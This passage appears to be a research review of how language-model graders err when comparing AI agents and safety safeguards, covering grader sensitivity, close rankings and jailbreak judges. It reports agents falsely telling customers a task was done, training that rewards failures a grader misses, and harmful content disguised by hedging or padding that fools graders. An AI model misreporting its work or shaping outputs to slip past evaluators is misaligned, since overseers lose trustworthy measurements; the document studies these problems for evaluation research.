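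In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) found that the choice of grader changed which agent ranked first on the full AgentRewardBench dataset. Expert labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and GPT-4o second, while a grader based on GPT-4o-mini put GPT-4o first. That grader marked 18.0% of failures as successes and overstated the success rate by 7.9 points. The rule-based grader marked 42.3% of successes as failures and understated the success rate by 8.6 points. Each grader reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

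The change of winner is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude and GPT-4o differed by only 1.1 points under the experts' labels (33.9% against 32.8%). Almost any imperfect grader could reverse a gap that small. The rule-based grader's reversal is more serious because, according to Li, it put Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o in the wrong order even though their true success rates differed by 9 points.

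Huang also found a sign that graders make some of the same errors on different agents. A statistical model trained on three agents' expert labels and grader verdicts predicted the fourth agent's successes from the grader's verdicts more accurately than the raw verdicts did. This held for all four agents and both graders. However, the improvement was in predictions for individual attempts, and a modest error in each agent's average can still distort a comparison between agents.

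The length of an attempt may be one reason that errors differ between web agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps to succeed would therefore have more of its successes wrongly marked as failures. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it does not show that length alone causes the drop. Li also cites Xue and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark Online-Mind2Web consists of tasks on websites, as reporting that graders inflate some agents' success rates more than others'.

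### Customer-service agents and close calls

A larger comparison of customer-service agents shows that a grader can rank systems well overall and still be unreliable at comparing two that perform similarly. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 agent configurations, built from 14 models by six providers. One language model played the customer, and another graded each conversation from 1 to 7 for service quality, giving the most weight to following policy and resolving the task. The benchmark set the reference labels mainly by checking whether the agent had left the database in the right state.

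The main grader, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as the reference labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. It misordered 0.9% of pairs (2 of 211) when the two success rates differed by at least 10 points, and 31% (27 of 87, interval 11.6% to 50.0%) when they differed by less. Three other graders were also less reliable on close pairs, and averaging all four did not reduce the 31% error rate.

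This agrees with Li's finding that graders can rank many agents reasonably well and still make poor decisions about neighbours in the ranking. But a grader with equal errors for every configuration would also misorder close pairs, so this result alone doesn't show that the grader treated any configuration differently. The reference labels are uncertain too. Each strong configuration's measured success rate had a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so when two differ by less than that, nobody can be sure which is better. Bodhwani and colleagues give two accounts of the 31% that are hard to reconcile. In one place they say that different graders misorder different pairs, so noise in the reference ranking cannot be the cause. In another they say that the graders misorder the same pairs, which is why averaging them doesn't help.

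Huang found a similar limit without any language-model grader, by comparing all 45 pairs of the ten highest-ranked submissions on SWE-bench Verified. To identify a winner, Huang weighted each repository equally and required a gap of at least 2 points with an interval that excluded zero. Only 5 pairs had a clear winner that did not depend on the weighting, and 39 were unresolved, even though each agent had attempted 500 issues. When a grader's verdict on two such agents differs from the test results, the test results may not show which agent is better either.

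Bodhwani and colleagues' rankings are better evidence that a grader's errors depend on the system being graded. As graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both gave the top three places to the three OpenAI configurations, which came 3rd, 7th and 9th by actual success. A configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 came first by actual success, but one grader ranked it 4th and the other ranked it 9th.

The grader's provider also mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and on the seven-point scale the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as a preference for agents from the same family, but their calculation compares the two graders with each other, so GPT-5.5 could equally have been too harsh on Claude agents. Li found only mixed signs of such a preference among the web agents. The Llama grader was stricter than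 average with Llama's own failures, as was every other grader.

The same study includes deliberate declines in performance, which Li's version pairs lack. Bodhwani and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations and crippled four of them, for example by cutting off its replies or limiting the number of steps. The average success rate was about 65% in the eight working configurations and 5% in the crippled ones. The grader that had access to the agent's actions gave every crippled configuration a lower average score than every working one. A second grader had access only to the conversation and rated how satisfied a customer would feel. It gave an average of 4.87 out of 7 to a crippled configuration that never completed a task, which equalled its highest average for any working configuration. That agent ran out of steps partway through each task, but its replies up to that point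 read as helpful. Whether a grader detected even this severe a collapse therefore depended on what information it had. The experiment did not include a decline of only a few points.

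## Why would a grader miss a new version's failures?

Li found that an unchanged grader can miss far more of one agent's failures than another's on the same tasks, but did not identify what in the outputs misleads the grader. The cause matters because it determines which updates could make a grader miss more failures. If long outputs mislead it, testers should be wary of updates that make a system take more steps, but if the cause is training against similar graders, they should be wary of almost any update.

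Most of the evidence is correlational, because researchers compared where the grader's errors fell across systems that differ in many ways at once. They have run experiments, deliberately changing one thing, on only three of the candidate causes: the agent's closing message, training against a grader, and failures that never reach the grader's input.

### More convincing failures

As a system improves, its crude failures should disappear first, and those that remain may look more like successes. This fits the link Li found between capability and missed failures in coding agents. It also fits the results for three of the four graders in Li's customer-service data, which passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed conversations 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. Claude was the more successful agent, but a comparison of only two agents can't separate the effect of capability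 from that of their other differences.

Graders may miss stronger agents' failures because those failures come closer to success, but comparing tasks by whether other agents solved them is a poor test of this idea. Web-agent graders missed 23% to 26% of failures on tasks that other agents solved, against 12.4% on tasks that no other agent solved. The trend roughly halved once Li allowed for differences between agents and between source benchmarks, and it then remained statistically clear for only 4 of 15 graders. Coding agents showed the opposite trend. Whether other agents solved a task is also a weak guide to how close a particular failed attempt came.

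A failure can also look convincing when the agent wasn't close to completing the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies customer-service agents that tell the customer a job is done when the database shows otherwise, for example by confirming a refund that was never issued. Advani calls this a false success, and contrasts it with an honest failure, in which the agent admits that it can't do the job or hands the customer to a human. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 36% were false successes, 44% were honest failures, and the rest were ambiguous.

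False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. False successes were much harder for graders to recognise, so their share of failures affects sensitivity, just as the mix of blatant and disguised failures did. A grader that flagged 80% of honest failures and 30% of false successes would have a sensitivity of about 74% if 13% of failures were false successes, and about 41% if 79% were. But Advani compared models from different developers, so the difference doesn't show that false successes become more common as one system improves.

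Advani tested how well five language models, each with several prompts, could tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a grader gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. Giving the graders the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise that figure. Graders also usually gave false successes lower failure scores than honest failures, with the false success scoring higher in only 18% to 30% of comparisons.

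### The agent's closing message

Advani attributes these errors to confident closing messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, three graders' failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for conversations that ended with a claim of completion than for those that ended with an admission of failure. But the rest of the conversation also differs between the two groups, so this association doesn't show that the closing message caused the lower scores. A simple text classifier that Advani trained to detect false successes did almost as well without the closing message as with it (AUROC 0.924 against 0.934), so the rest of the conversation also contains plenty of clues that a success is false.

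Removing the closing message from the graders' input is a better test. If the message were mainly what misled them, they should have become much better at detecting false successes without it. AUROC rose by less than 0.08 for four of the five graders and fell slightly for the fifth, and all five stayed between 0.52 and 0.64. Graders also remained more suspicious of honest failures without the closing message, even when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.

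Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they confidently claimed success, while the tool calls stayed the same. Two graders, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations that had contained an explicit admission of failure (24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 39%). Advani reports no control in which the graders judged the original conversations again, so some of the changes may be noise, although Advani's settings should have kept that low. Replacing an admission of failure with a claim of success therefore probably does change some verdicts.

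Li ran a much larger randomised experiment on coding agents and found no average effect. It covered 21 agents and 100 issues, and each grader judged every patch under three conditions:

- the patch alone
- the patch with the agent's own final message about it
- the patch with a message that the same agent had written about a different issue, as a placebo

Li had predicted that graders would miss more failures if they saw the agent's closing message along with its patch. Compared with showing the patch alone, adding the message changed the missed-failure rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash (interval −4.2 to +1.0), −0.5 for GPT-5 mini (−2.8 to +1.7) and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol (−1.8 to +3.5). The placebo made no detectable difference either. The intervals allow for a small effect, but not one large enough to explain the differences of 20 points or more that Li found between strong and weak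 agents. Closing messages could not have caused those differences anyway, because the graders in the main study saw only the patches.

The two experiments are compatible because they made different changes. Advani changed an admission of failure into a claim of success, in conversations where the grader had little other evidence besides the record of tool calls. Li added the agent's actual final message to a patch that the grader could inspect. If coding agents nearly always finish by claiming success, that message would give the grader little information. The average effect could also be zero because positive and negative effects cancel out. For Gemini, the effect seemed to vary between agents, from −20 to +11 points (p = 0.032), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the other two graders showed no such variation.

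If a new model version stops admitting failure and starts claiming success, its team has some reason to distrust the grader. For coding agents, hiding the final message from the grader is unlikely to fix much.

### Habits that only the grader penalises

The clearest reversal in Li's study came from a habit unrelated to whether the agent succeeded. The study used public conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 tasks four times, giving 1,240 conversations. The reference label depended on whether the database ended in the right state.

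On the retail tasks, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, so GPT-4o was 9.0 points behind (interval 2.5 to 16.0). Three graders also put GPT-4o behind but exaggerated the gap, at 11.3 to 21.1 points. The grader GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead (interval 11.8 to 24.1). Its estimate of the difference was off by nearly 27 points, and a developer relying on it would have confidently picked the worse agent.

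GPT-6 Sol missed few of GPT-4o's failures. Across both agents and both kinds of task, it passed only 7% of failed conversations. But it also flagged 79% of successful ones. On the same tasks, it was 22.8 percentage points less likely to pass a success by Claude than one by GPT-4o.

Li traced the difference to a rule in the benchmark's policies against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations, and averaged 0.5 violations across all of them. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but the graders' prompt included the full policy and an instruction to count a conversation as successful only if the agent had followed it.

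GPT-6 Sol's written explanations point to the same rule. It flagged 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about 111 (31.7%) of the explanations. It flagged 236 of GPT-4o's successes and never cited the rule. Li's success rates imply about 391 successes for Claude and 348 for GPT-4o, so GPT-6 Sol flagged about 90% of Claude's and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had not flagged the 111 conversations, Claude's figure would have been about 61%, below GPT-4o's.

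This calculation assumes that GPT-6 Sol had no other reason to flag those conversations, which may be false. Li identified the explanations by keyword after seeing the reversal, and a grader's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. A direct test would be to remove the rule from the prompt and grade the same conversations again. Still, the count of mixed turns doesn't depend on anything GPT-6 Sol wrote, and the difference between the agents is very large.

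GPT-6 Sol was the worst of the four as a substitute for the database check but may have been the best judge of policy compliance, so whether it was wrong depends on what the developer wants to measure. Agents often pass the database check while breaking procedural rules. According to Advani, Cao and colleagues (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-bench. Any of those rules could become a source of grader error if an update changes how often the agent follows it.

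A habit like this hides failures indirectly when two versions are compared. Suppose the old version mixes tool calls with replies and the new one doesn't, but the new one completes fewer tasks. The grader might catch nearly every failure by both versions, and its scores could still show an improvement because only the old version triggers the false alarms.

### Longer outputs

Newer agents may also take more steps, or write more, than older ones. The fall in web-agent graders' recognition of successes, from the shortest attempts to the longest, differed between the three graders that Ameur and colleagues list:

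| Grader | Successes passed, shortest third of attempts | Successes passed, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Ameur and colleagues do not cite the analysis behind these figures, so their origin is unclear. The longest third also includes attempts that hit a length cap, and long attempts probably come from harder tasks. Either could account for part of the fall. Ameur and colleagues have planned, but not run, an experiment that would show graders the same attempt in different forms.

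Even taken at face value, the table covers false alarms, not missed failures. A new version that became more concise would draw fewer false alarms, and the drop could hide a rise in failures.

Other studies measured overall accuracy, which combines the two kinds of error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge an agent's individual steps. On the longest quarter of attempts, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and accuracy at finding the first mistake by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The strongest models generally had smaller drops. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), accuracy was fairly stable for attempts shorter than about 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for graders that had to read two attempts at once and pick the better one.

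The pattern is less consistent for long written answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided the outputs in six datasets into quarters by length and tested four strong graders on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length in three of the datasets but did not fall consistently in the other three. Length may therefore matter mainly when it makes the decisive evidence harder to find.

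Advani suggests that length can also make graders miss failures. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, graders saw only the sequence of calls an agent made to the apps. Advani concludes that they treated long, complex sequences as a sign of completed work, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. But the evidence for this is mixed. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure (51 against 34), which fits this explanation. On the easiest tasks they made fewer (23 against 37), so a bias toward length should have made graders less likely to accept the false claims there.

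### Training against a grader

A developer may use one grader to train a system and a similar one to test it. Training then rewards whatever the grader passes, including failures it misses. Li cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) for the main result on this. When a system is optimised for long enough against a fixed reward model, which scores outputs during training, its true quality declines while its score keeps rising.

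Consider the grader that caught 36 of 40 failures in 1,000 outputs and missed four disguised ones. Suppose the developer trains the system until it stops producing the kinds of output the grader flagged, and nothing else changes. The four disguised failures remain, and the grader passes all of them if its verdicts are consistent. The true failure rate has fallen from 4% to 0.4%, but the grader's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to zero. Its flagged rate would now stay the same even if disguised failures became ten times as common. They might well become more common, because training rewards them as much as it rewards good outputs.

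Testers can use a different grader from the one used in training, but this helps only if the two graders miss different failures, and they may often miss the same ones. In the earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues draw on, the errors of three web-agent graders were related even among attempts with the same true outcome and similar length. Two of the three shared an underlying model.

Human raters can be misled in the same way. Li cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept a system's wrong outputs. This affects validation as well as training. If the experts who write the reference labels mistake a new version's failures for acceptable outputs, the table records them as acceptable. When the grader passes them too, its measured sensitivity looks excellent. Persuasive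 wording doesn't affect executed tests and database checks, although a system can learn to exploit gaps in them.

Training against a grader has the strongest theoretical case of the candidate causes, because training searches for outputs that a grader scores highly. The experiments show what training does to a system, but they don't measure how much a safety grader's error changes between real releases. Li's coding data can't fill that gap, because they don't record which graders, if any, the developers trained their models against.

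### Graders from the same family

Graders may prefer outputs from models like themselves. One proposed reason is that these outputs are familiar. According to Li, Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that language models favour text that is predictable to them. Successive versions usually come from the same family, so a constant preference would affect both versions' scores and partly cancel when they are compared. The preference would matter more if a developer switched to a model from another company, or trained the new version on text written by the grader's family.

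The evidence from agents is mixed. Li made 14 comparisons between a web-agent grader's treatment of its own family and of other agents on the same tasks, and three were statistically clear:

- A Claude grader missed Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures (interval 0.6 to 10.7).
- A Qwen grader passed Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often (interval 2.0 to 20.2).
- The Llama grader missed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often (interval 2.5 to 13.4).

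The Llama result contradicts the idea that graders favor models from their own family. The Claude result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average for all 15 graders was 5.0 points. Only the Qwen grader shows a clear preference, and one clear result in 14 comparisons could easily be chance.

The customer-service conversations have the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient with Claude's failures, but so were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, did the opposite. GPT-6 Sol's preference also seems to have come largely from the rule about mixed turns. In Huang's study, the GPT-4o-mini grader put GPT-4o ahead of Claude, which is consistent with a family preference, but this is a single case and the two agents were almost tied. These results show only association, because none of the studies gave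 a grader the same output under different authorship or style. A family preference may exist, but other differences between the agents explain most of these results at least as well.

### Failures missing from the validation sample

A grader may catch a kind of failure that the old system never produced, but validation on that system can't confirm it, and some kinds seem especially hard to catch. According to *Aligning Agents via Planning*, graders tend to reward an agent for retrying after an error even if it just repeats the call that failed. Weaker graders also often pass an agent that carries out the user's original request after the user has changed it. Validating a grader on an agent that rarely retried, or with users who never changed their requests, could miss these weaknesses.

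Advani's text classifiers give some idea of how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar outputs. One trained on seven model families and tested on an eighth had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.94 on familiar models. But the eighth family had attempted the same tasks as the others, which made the test easier. On new tasks, AUROC was 0.83. When Advani trained a classifier on conversations by two models from 2024 and tested it on newer models and a later version of the benchmark, AUROC was 0.73. For transfer between airline and retail conversations, it was about 0.67. New tasks and subject matter therefore lowered AUROC more than a new model alone did. These classifiers learn from word patterns, so a language model used as a grader may be less affected by unfamiliar wording.

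A grader cannot detect a failure that leaves no trace in what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A grader that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. Its input was identical for each faulty run and the correct run it came from, so it flagged the correct runs just as often. Its Youden's J for these faults was therefore zero, meaning that its flags carried no information about them.

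The same model flagged every one of those faults when Mohammadi told it to check each step, and it raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs (the upper bound of the interval is 3.6%). This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the candidate causes, though it comes from a simple artificial setting with faults Mohammadi designed. A grader that reads only final replies could be accurate for an old version whose mistakes show up there, but useless for a new version that makes its mistakes in earlier steps.

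## Can grader error make the weaker safeguard look stronger?

Developers compare safeguards as well as model versions, for example by running one model with two different filters. Safeguards change the model's outputs, so a grader can receive very different text from two configurations of the same model.

Refusal training produces short, formulaic refusals, which are easy to label. Other safeguards leave text that is harder to label. A filter that stops a response partway through leaves a fragment, and a grader that looks for a complete answer might mark it safe even if it already contains the dangerous step. Some training methods make a model produce garbled text in place of harmful content. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the outputs of one such defence, Circuit Breakers, may make graders less accurate, but it does not test any safeguards.

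Starting with GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI trained its models to give "safe completions", answers that are as helpful as possible without including dangerous details. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. A newer model asked about a toxic chemical might explain symptoms and safe storage instead of giving a one-line refusal. When such an answer goes wrong, the harmful detail appears among warnings and useful general information, so a failure can look much like a good answer.

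Human labellers face the same problem. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, told their labellers to ignore how a response opens. A response that apologises and then gives actionable help still counts as a failure, while a safe completion is acceptable even if it begins by agreeing. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, had nine people label the same 40 responses. The labellers' reliability score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for whether a response broke the rules, but only 0.54 for whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave real help.

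### A reversal between two configurations

Suppose a developer tests two configurations of one model on the same prompts. Configuration A mostly refuses, and its failures are usually blatant. Configuration B gives partial help, and most of its failures are hedged answers that mix warnings with harmful detail. A fails 5% of the time and B fails 7%. The grader's specificity is 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 on A and 0.60 on B. For 10,000 outputs from each, the expected counts are:

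| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 500 | 700 |
| True failures that the grader flags | 475 | 420 |
| Acceptable outputs that the grader flags | 190 | 186 |
| All flags | 665 (6.65%) | 606 (6.06%) |
| Missed failures | 25 | 280 |

B fails 40% more often than A, but the grader flags it less often. A developer who relied on the flags would choose B and would not know about 280 of its failures.

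A grader that catches 95% of blatant failures can still have a sensitivity of only 0.60 on B if 70% of B's failures are hedged and it catches 45% of those. B looks stronger than A when sensitivity on B drops below about 0.68, because the ratio of B's J to A's J then falls below 5/7, the ratio of A's true failure rate to B's.

The example depends on specificity staying the same. B's acceptable answers are also hedged, so the grader might mistake more of them for failures. If its specificity on B were 0.97 instead of 0.98, it would wrongly flag 279 acceptable answers, and B's flagged rate would be 6.99%, above A's. The order would then be right, but only because the false alarms offset the missed failures. A reversal like this therefore requires a grader that tends to pass hedged answers, whether or not they are acceptable. If hedging instead makes the grader err more in both directions, it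 may still put A and B in the right order.

### Which hedged answers count as failures

The true failure rates in the table also depend on the labelling rule. Schwinn and colleagues rated outputs from 1 to 5 and counted everything from 3 up as harmful. Level 3 covers partial compliance, such as some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. An attempt to help counted as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance, and told labellers to treat generic or hedged responses as acceptable.

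Under the stricter rule, many of B's 490 hedged failures might be acceptable. If all of them were, B would fail 2.1% of the time and would be much safer than A. The flagged rates would then be in the right order, although the grader would overstate B's failure rate almost threefold. When a grader and labellers disagree about hedged answers, testers therefore need to check whether both are applying the same rule before treating the difference as grader error.

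### How much the style of an output matters

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders on 596 outputs, each labelled by three people. A classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, caught 97.4% of the failures. The other three graders, small general-purpose models that Gao prompted for the task, caught 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9%. By Gao's figures, people found about 270 failures, while the classifier flagged about 315 outputs and the least sensitive model about 18. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better instructions might have helped the weaker graders.

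When Gao placed harmless text around harmful content, the three prompted graders reversed 57% to 100% of their correct flags, while the classifier reversed 3.4%. Because the harmful content didn't change, this is direct evidence that presentation alone can lower sensitivity. However, two of the three high figures come from only 47 and 16 outputs, and Gao wrote the added text, whereas a real safeguard would produce its own kind of hedging. The classifier's result also shows that the problem depends on the grader. If a grader kept its sensitivity of 0.95 on B, B's flagged rate would be about 8.5%, clearly above A's.

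Response length can matter too, because some graders read only the start of a response. Gao's graders read only the first 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. If a configuration's responses opened with long caveats, harmful details could come after that point, and the grader would pass them without reading them.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) offers some evidence that a good grader can remain accurate without the easy cases. Mu ran six graders on two human-labelled sets, one of 400 responses that included refusals and one of 330 that had none. The best grader, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its F1 fell from 92.5% on the first set to 89.3% on the second. Mu concludes from this pattern across the graders that ambiguous non-refusals are harder to classify.

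But failures were also rarer in the second set, which by itself lowers F1. JADES's false-alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 3.9%, and its reported accuracy and F1 imply a sensitivity of about 91% on both sets. The drop in F1 therefore isn't evidence that JADES got worse. This comparison is rough because the two sets differ in their models and attacks. JADES's developers also built the first set.

Crayton's audit is closer to a comparison of configurations, because the same models answered the same questions and only the follow-up prompt changed. Under the reference labels, the effect of the confident prompt shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3. Of the two other effects Crayton checked, one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0 and the other hardly changed, from −16.3 to −16.7.

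Changing only seven of the 600 reference labels behind the 2.3-point effect would reduce it to zero. Those labels came from a language model, Mistral Large 3. Labels from a second language model, MiniMax M3, also gave an effect of 2.3 points, but the two models disagreed on 4.75% of labels overall. The matching estimates don't show that people would have given the same labels.

Crayton's scorer also shows how a safeguard could change a grader's error rate without changing how the grader treats any particular kind of output. Fixed rules labelled the clear responses, and a language model labelled the ambiguous ones. The signed bias of the whole scorer is

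b = r·b_model + (1 − r)·b_rules,

where r is the share of responses that go to the language model. A configuration that replaced flat refusals with hedged answers would probably raise r. In Crayton's sample of 550 mostly difficult responses, 48% went to the language model, and F1 was 0.545 on those and 0.762 on the rest. The language model had the harder cases, so these figures don't show that it was the worse of the two. They do show that a change in r could matter.

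### Human labels across attacks, models and topics

Schwinn and colleagues tested four graders on the outputs of four open-weight models under five attack methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. Their paper usually gives the number of human labels as 6,642, but once as 6,442. The higher figure is right, because it is the sum of 2,370 labels by the researchers and 4,272 by outside annotators. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. Harmless outputs were probably the majority, because the paper reports fewer outputs at each higher harm score.

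To measure accuracy, they took 2,746 outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy varied with all three conditions:

- **Model:** On responses to unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.
- **Attack:** On Llama's outputs, the AUROC of a grader called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.
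- **Topic:** Keeping only the 41 requests on which the graders did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels.

The same HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of outputs in Gao's study and 88% in the set with refusals that Mu used. The difference is probably mainly due to how Schwinn and colleagues chose what to label. They first ran another grader, StrongREJECT, on everything and sent human annotators only the outputs it flagged. Most attack attempts fail, so labelling the rest would have spent their budget on obvious refusals.

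This choice means that the study cannot measure how many failures the graders miss overall. Nobody labelled the failures that StrongREJECT missed, so the other graders' sensitivity is known only for failures that it caught. The choice also makes the graders look worse on harmless outputs, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample. An exact copy of StrongREJECT would flag the whole sample and score 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary outputs. The paper's claim that graders perform little better than a coin flip therefore applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT has already flagged. The differences between models and attacks are more informative, although the filter may have let through different kinds of output in each condition.

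Schwinn and colleagues then corrected the attacks' success rates by multiplying them by precision, the share of flagged outputs that are true failures. In one of their examples, this moved the attack with the highest success rate to last place. Testers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the resulting outputs, so false alarms accumulate. A grader with a specificity of 0.98 would raise at least one false alarm in 100 acceptable outputs about 87% of the time. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request before concluding that the model's safeguards have failed.

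Their correction changed the order of attacks, but it wouldn't fix the comparison between A and B. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes the false alarms and leaves the rate of failures that the grader caught, which equals sensitivity times the true failure rate. The corrected rates are 4.75% for A and 4.20% for B, so B still looks safer. Gao also recommends this correction, but notes that it doesn't fix low sensitivity.

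A panel of graders might not help either. Schwinn and colleagues found that graders were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously about the outputs for a request. If several graders are all lenient towards hedged answers, taking a majority vote won't correct for it.

### Whether relative grades survive grader error

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, accepts that its grader makes many mistakes but argues that the grades are still useful. On human-labelled responses, the grader missed 16.4% of failures and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses. Maple and colleagues therefore warn against treating the flagged rates as precise. They divide each system's flagged rate by the rate for a fixed reference system, which they say cancels part of the error common to all systems. They add that errors may differ between systems and may not cancel in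 every comparison.

The published error rates came from a human-labelled set in the same project, but they cannot have held on the benchmark itself. A grader with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of outputs even if no system ever failed. On the benchmark, the grader flagged only 11.08% of outputs on ordinary prompts and 18.65% on jailbreak prompts. Its overall false-alarm rate was no higher than these benchmark rates, as long as it flagged failures at least as often as acceptable outputs. The human-labelled set may have had a very different mix of outputs, because its 859 responses were generated from only 15 original prompts, while the benchmark had 264.

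Dividing by a reference system doesn't remove all shared error either. If a grader misses the same share of every system's failures and raises no false alarms, the ratio of flagged rates is correct. False alarms move that ratio closer to 1. Suppose the grader misses 16.4% of failures and flags 5% of acceptable outputs. If the reference system fails 4% of the time and another fails 12%, their flagged rates are 8.1% and 14.4%. The second system fails three times as often, which MLCommons would grade "Poor", but the ratio of the flagged rates is about 1.8, which it would grade "Fair".

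Broad grades give some protection against grader errors that differ between systems. MLCommons grades a system "Good" if its flagged rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference. With A as the reference, B's true ratio is 1.4 and its measured ratio is 0.91, so B gets a "Good" either way. Readers who see only the grade wouldn't wrongly conclude that B is safer, but they also wouldn't learn that it fails 40% more often than A. If a system's ratio were near the edge of a grade's range, the same error could change its grade.

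The benchmark may also contain a real case of a weak system looking strong. Three of the eight systems had lower flagged rates on jailbreak prompts than on ordinary ones. Maple and colleagues say that these systems may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the grader may have failed to understand disguised responses. Their results don't show which explanation is right. They excluded one attack from the results because of a problem with the grader.

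### Too few failures to check

The better a safeguard works, the less evidence there is about the grader's sensitivity to its failures. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses from four models to check the grader behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. The grader flags a response only if it passes all three thresholds, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, which helps explain why the grader makes many more missed-failure errors than false alarms.

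| Model | Labelled failures | Missed-failure rate (95% interval) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 24.7% (16.8% to 34.8%) | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 161 | 23.0% (17.2% to 30.1%) | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | cannot be calculated | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | cannot be calculated | 0.0% |

Timm and colleagues conclude that grader error doesn't affect comparisons between models. The table offers some support for this when the models are Gemini and Grok, but none for comparisons that include a model with a strong safeguard. Of the four models in the leaderboard's headline results, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in this check. The others, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, came out later.

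The similar rates for Gemini and Grok are also weaker evidence than they seem. For these two models, the researchers deliberately labelled about as many flagged responses as passed ones, and the table doesn't adjust for this. In the sample, 21 of the 104 Gemini responses that the grader passed were failures. If the grader flagged only 10% of Gemini's responses in a full test, and the same share of passed responses were failures, it would miss about two-thirds of all failures rather than a quarter. The true missed-failure rates of Gemini and Grok could differ much more than the rates in the table do.

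GPT-5.5's zero came from a second round of labelling. The labellers first marked five of its responses as failures, all of which the grader had missed. When people reviewed these five again without knowing the earlier labels, they judged them all acceptable. The second verdicts may well be right, and some of the five may have been safe completions, though Timm and colleagues don't describe them. But they rechecked only the 84 responses on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed. This couldn't catch failures that both had missed, so the final error rates probably make the grader look more accurate than it is.

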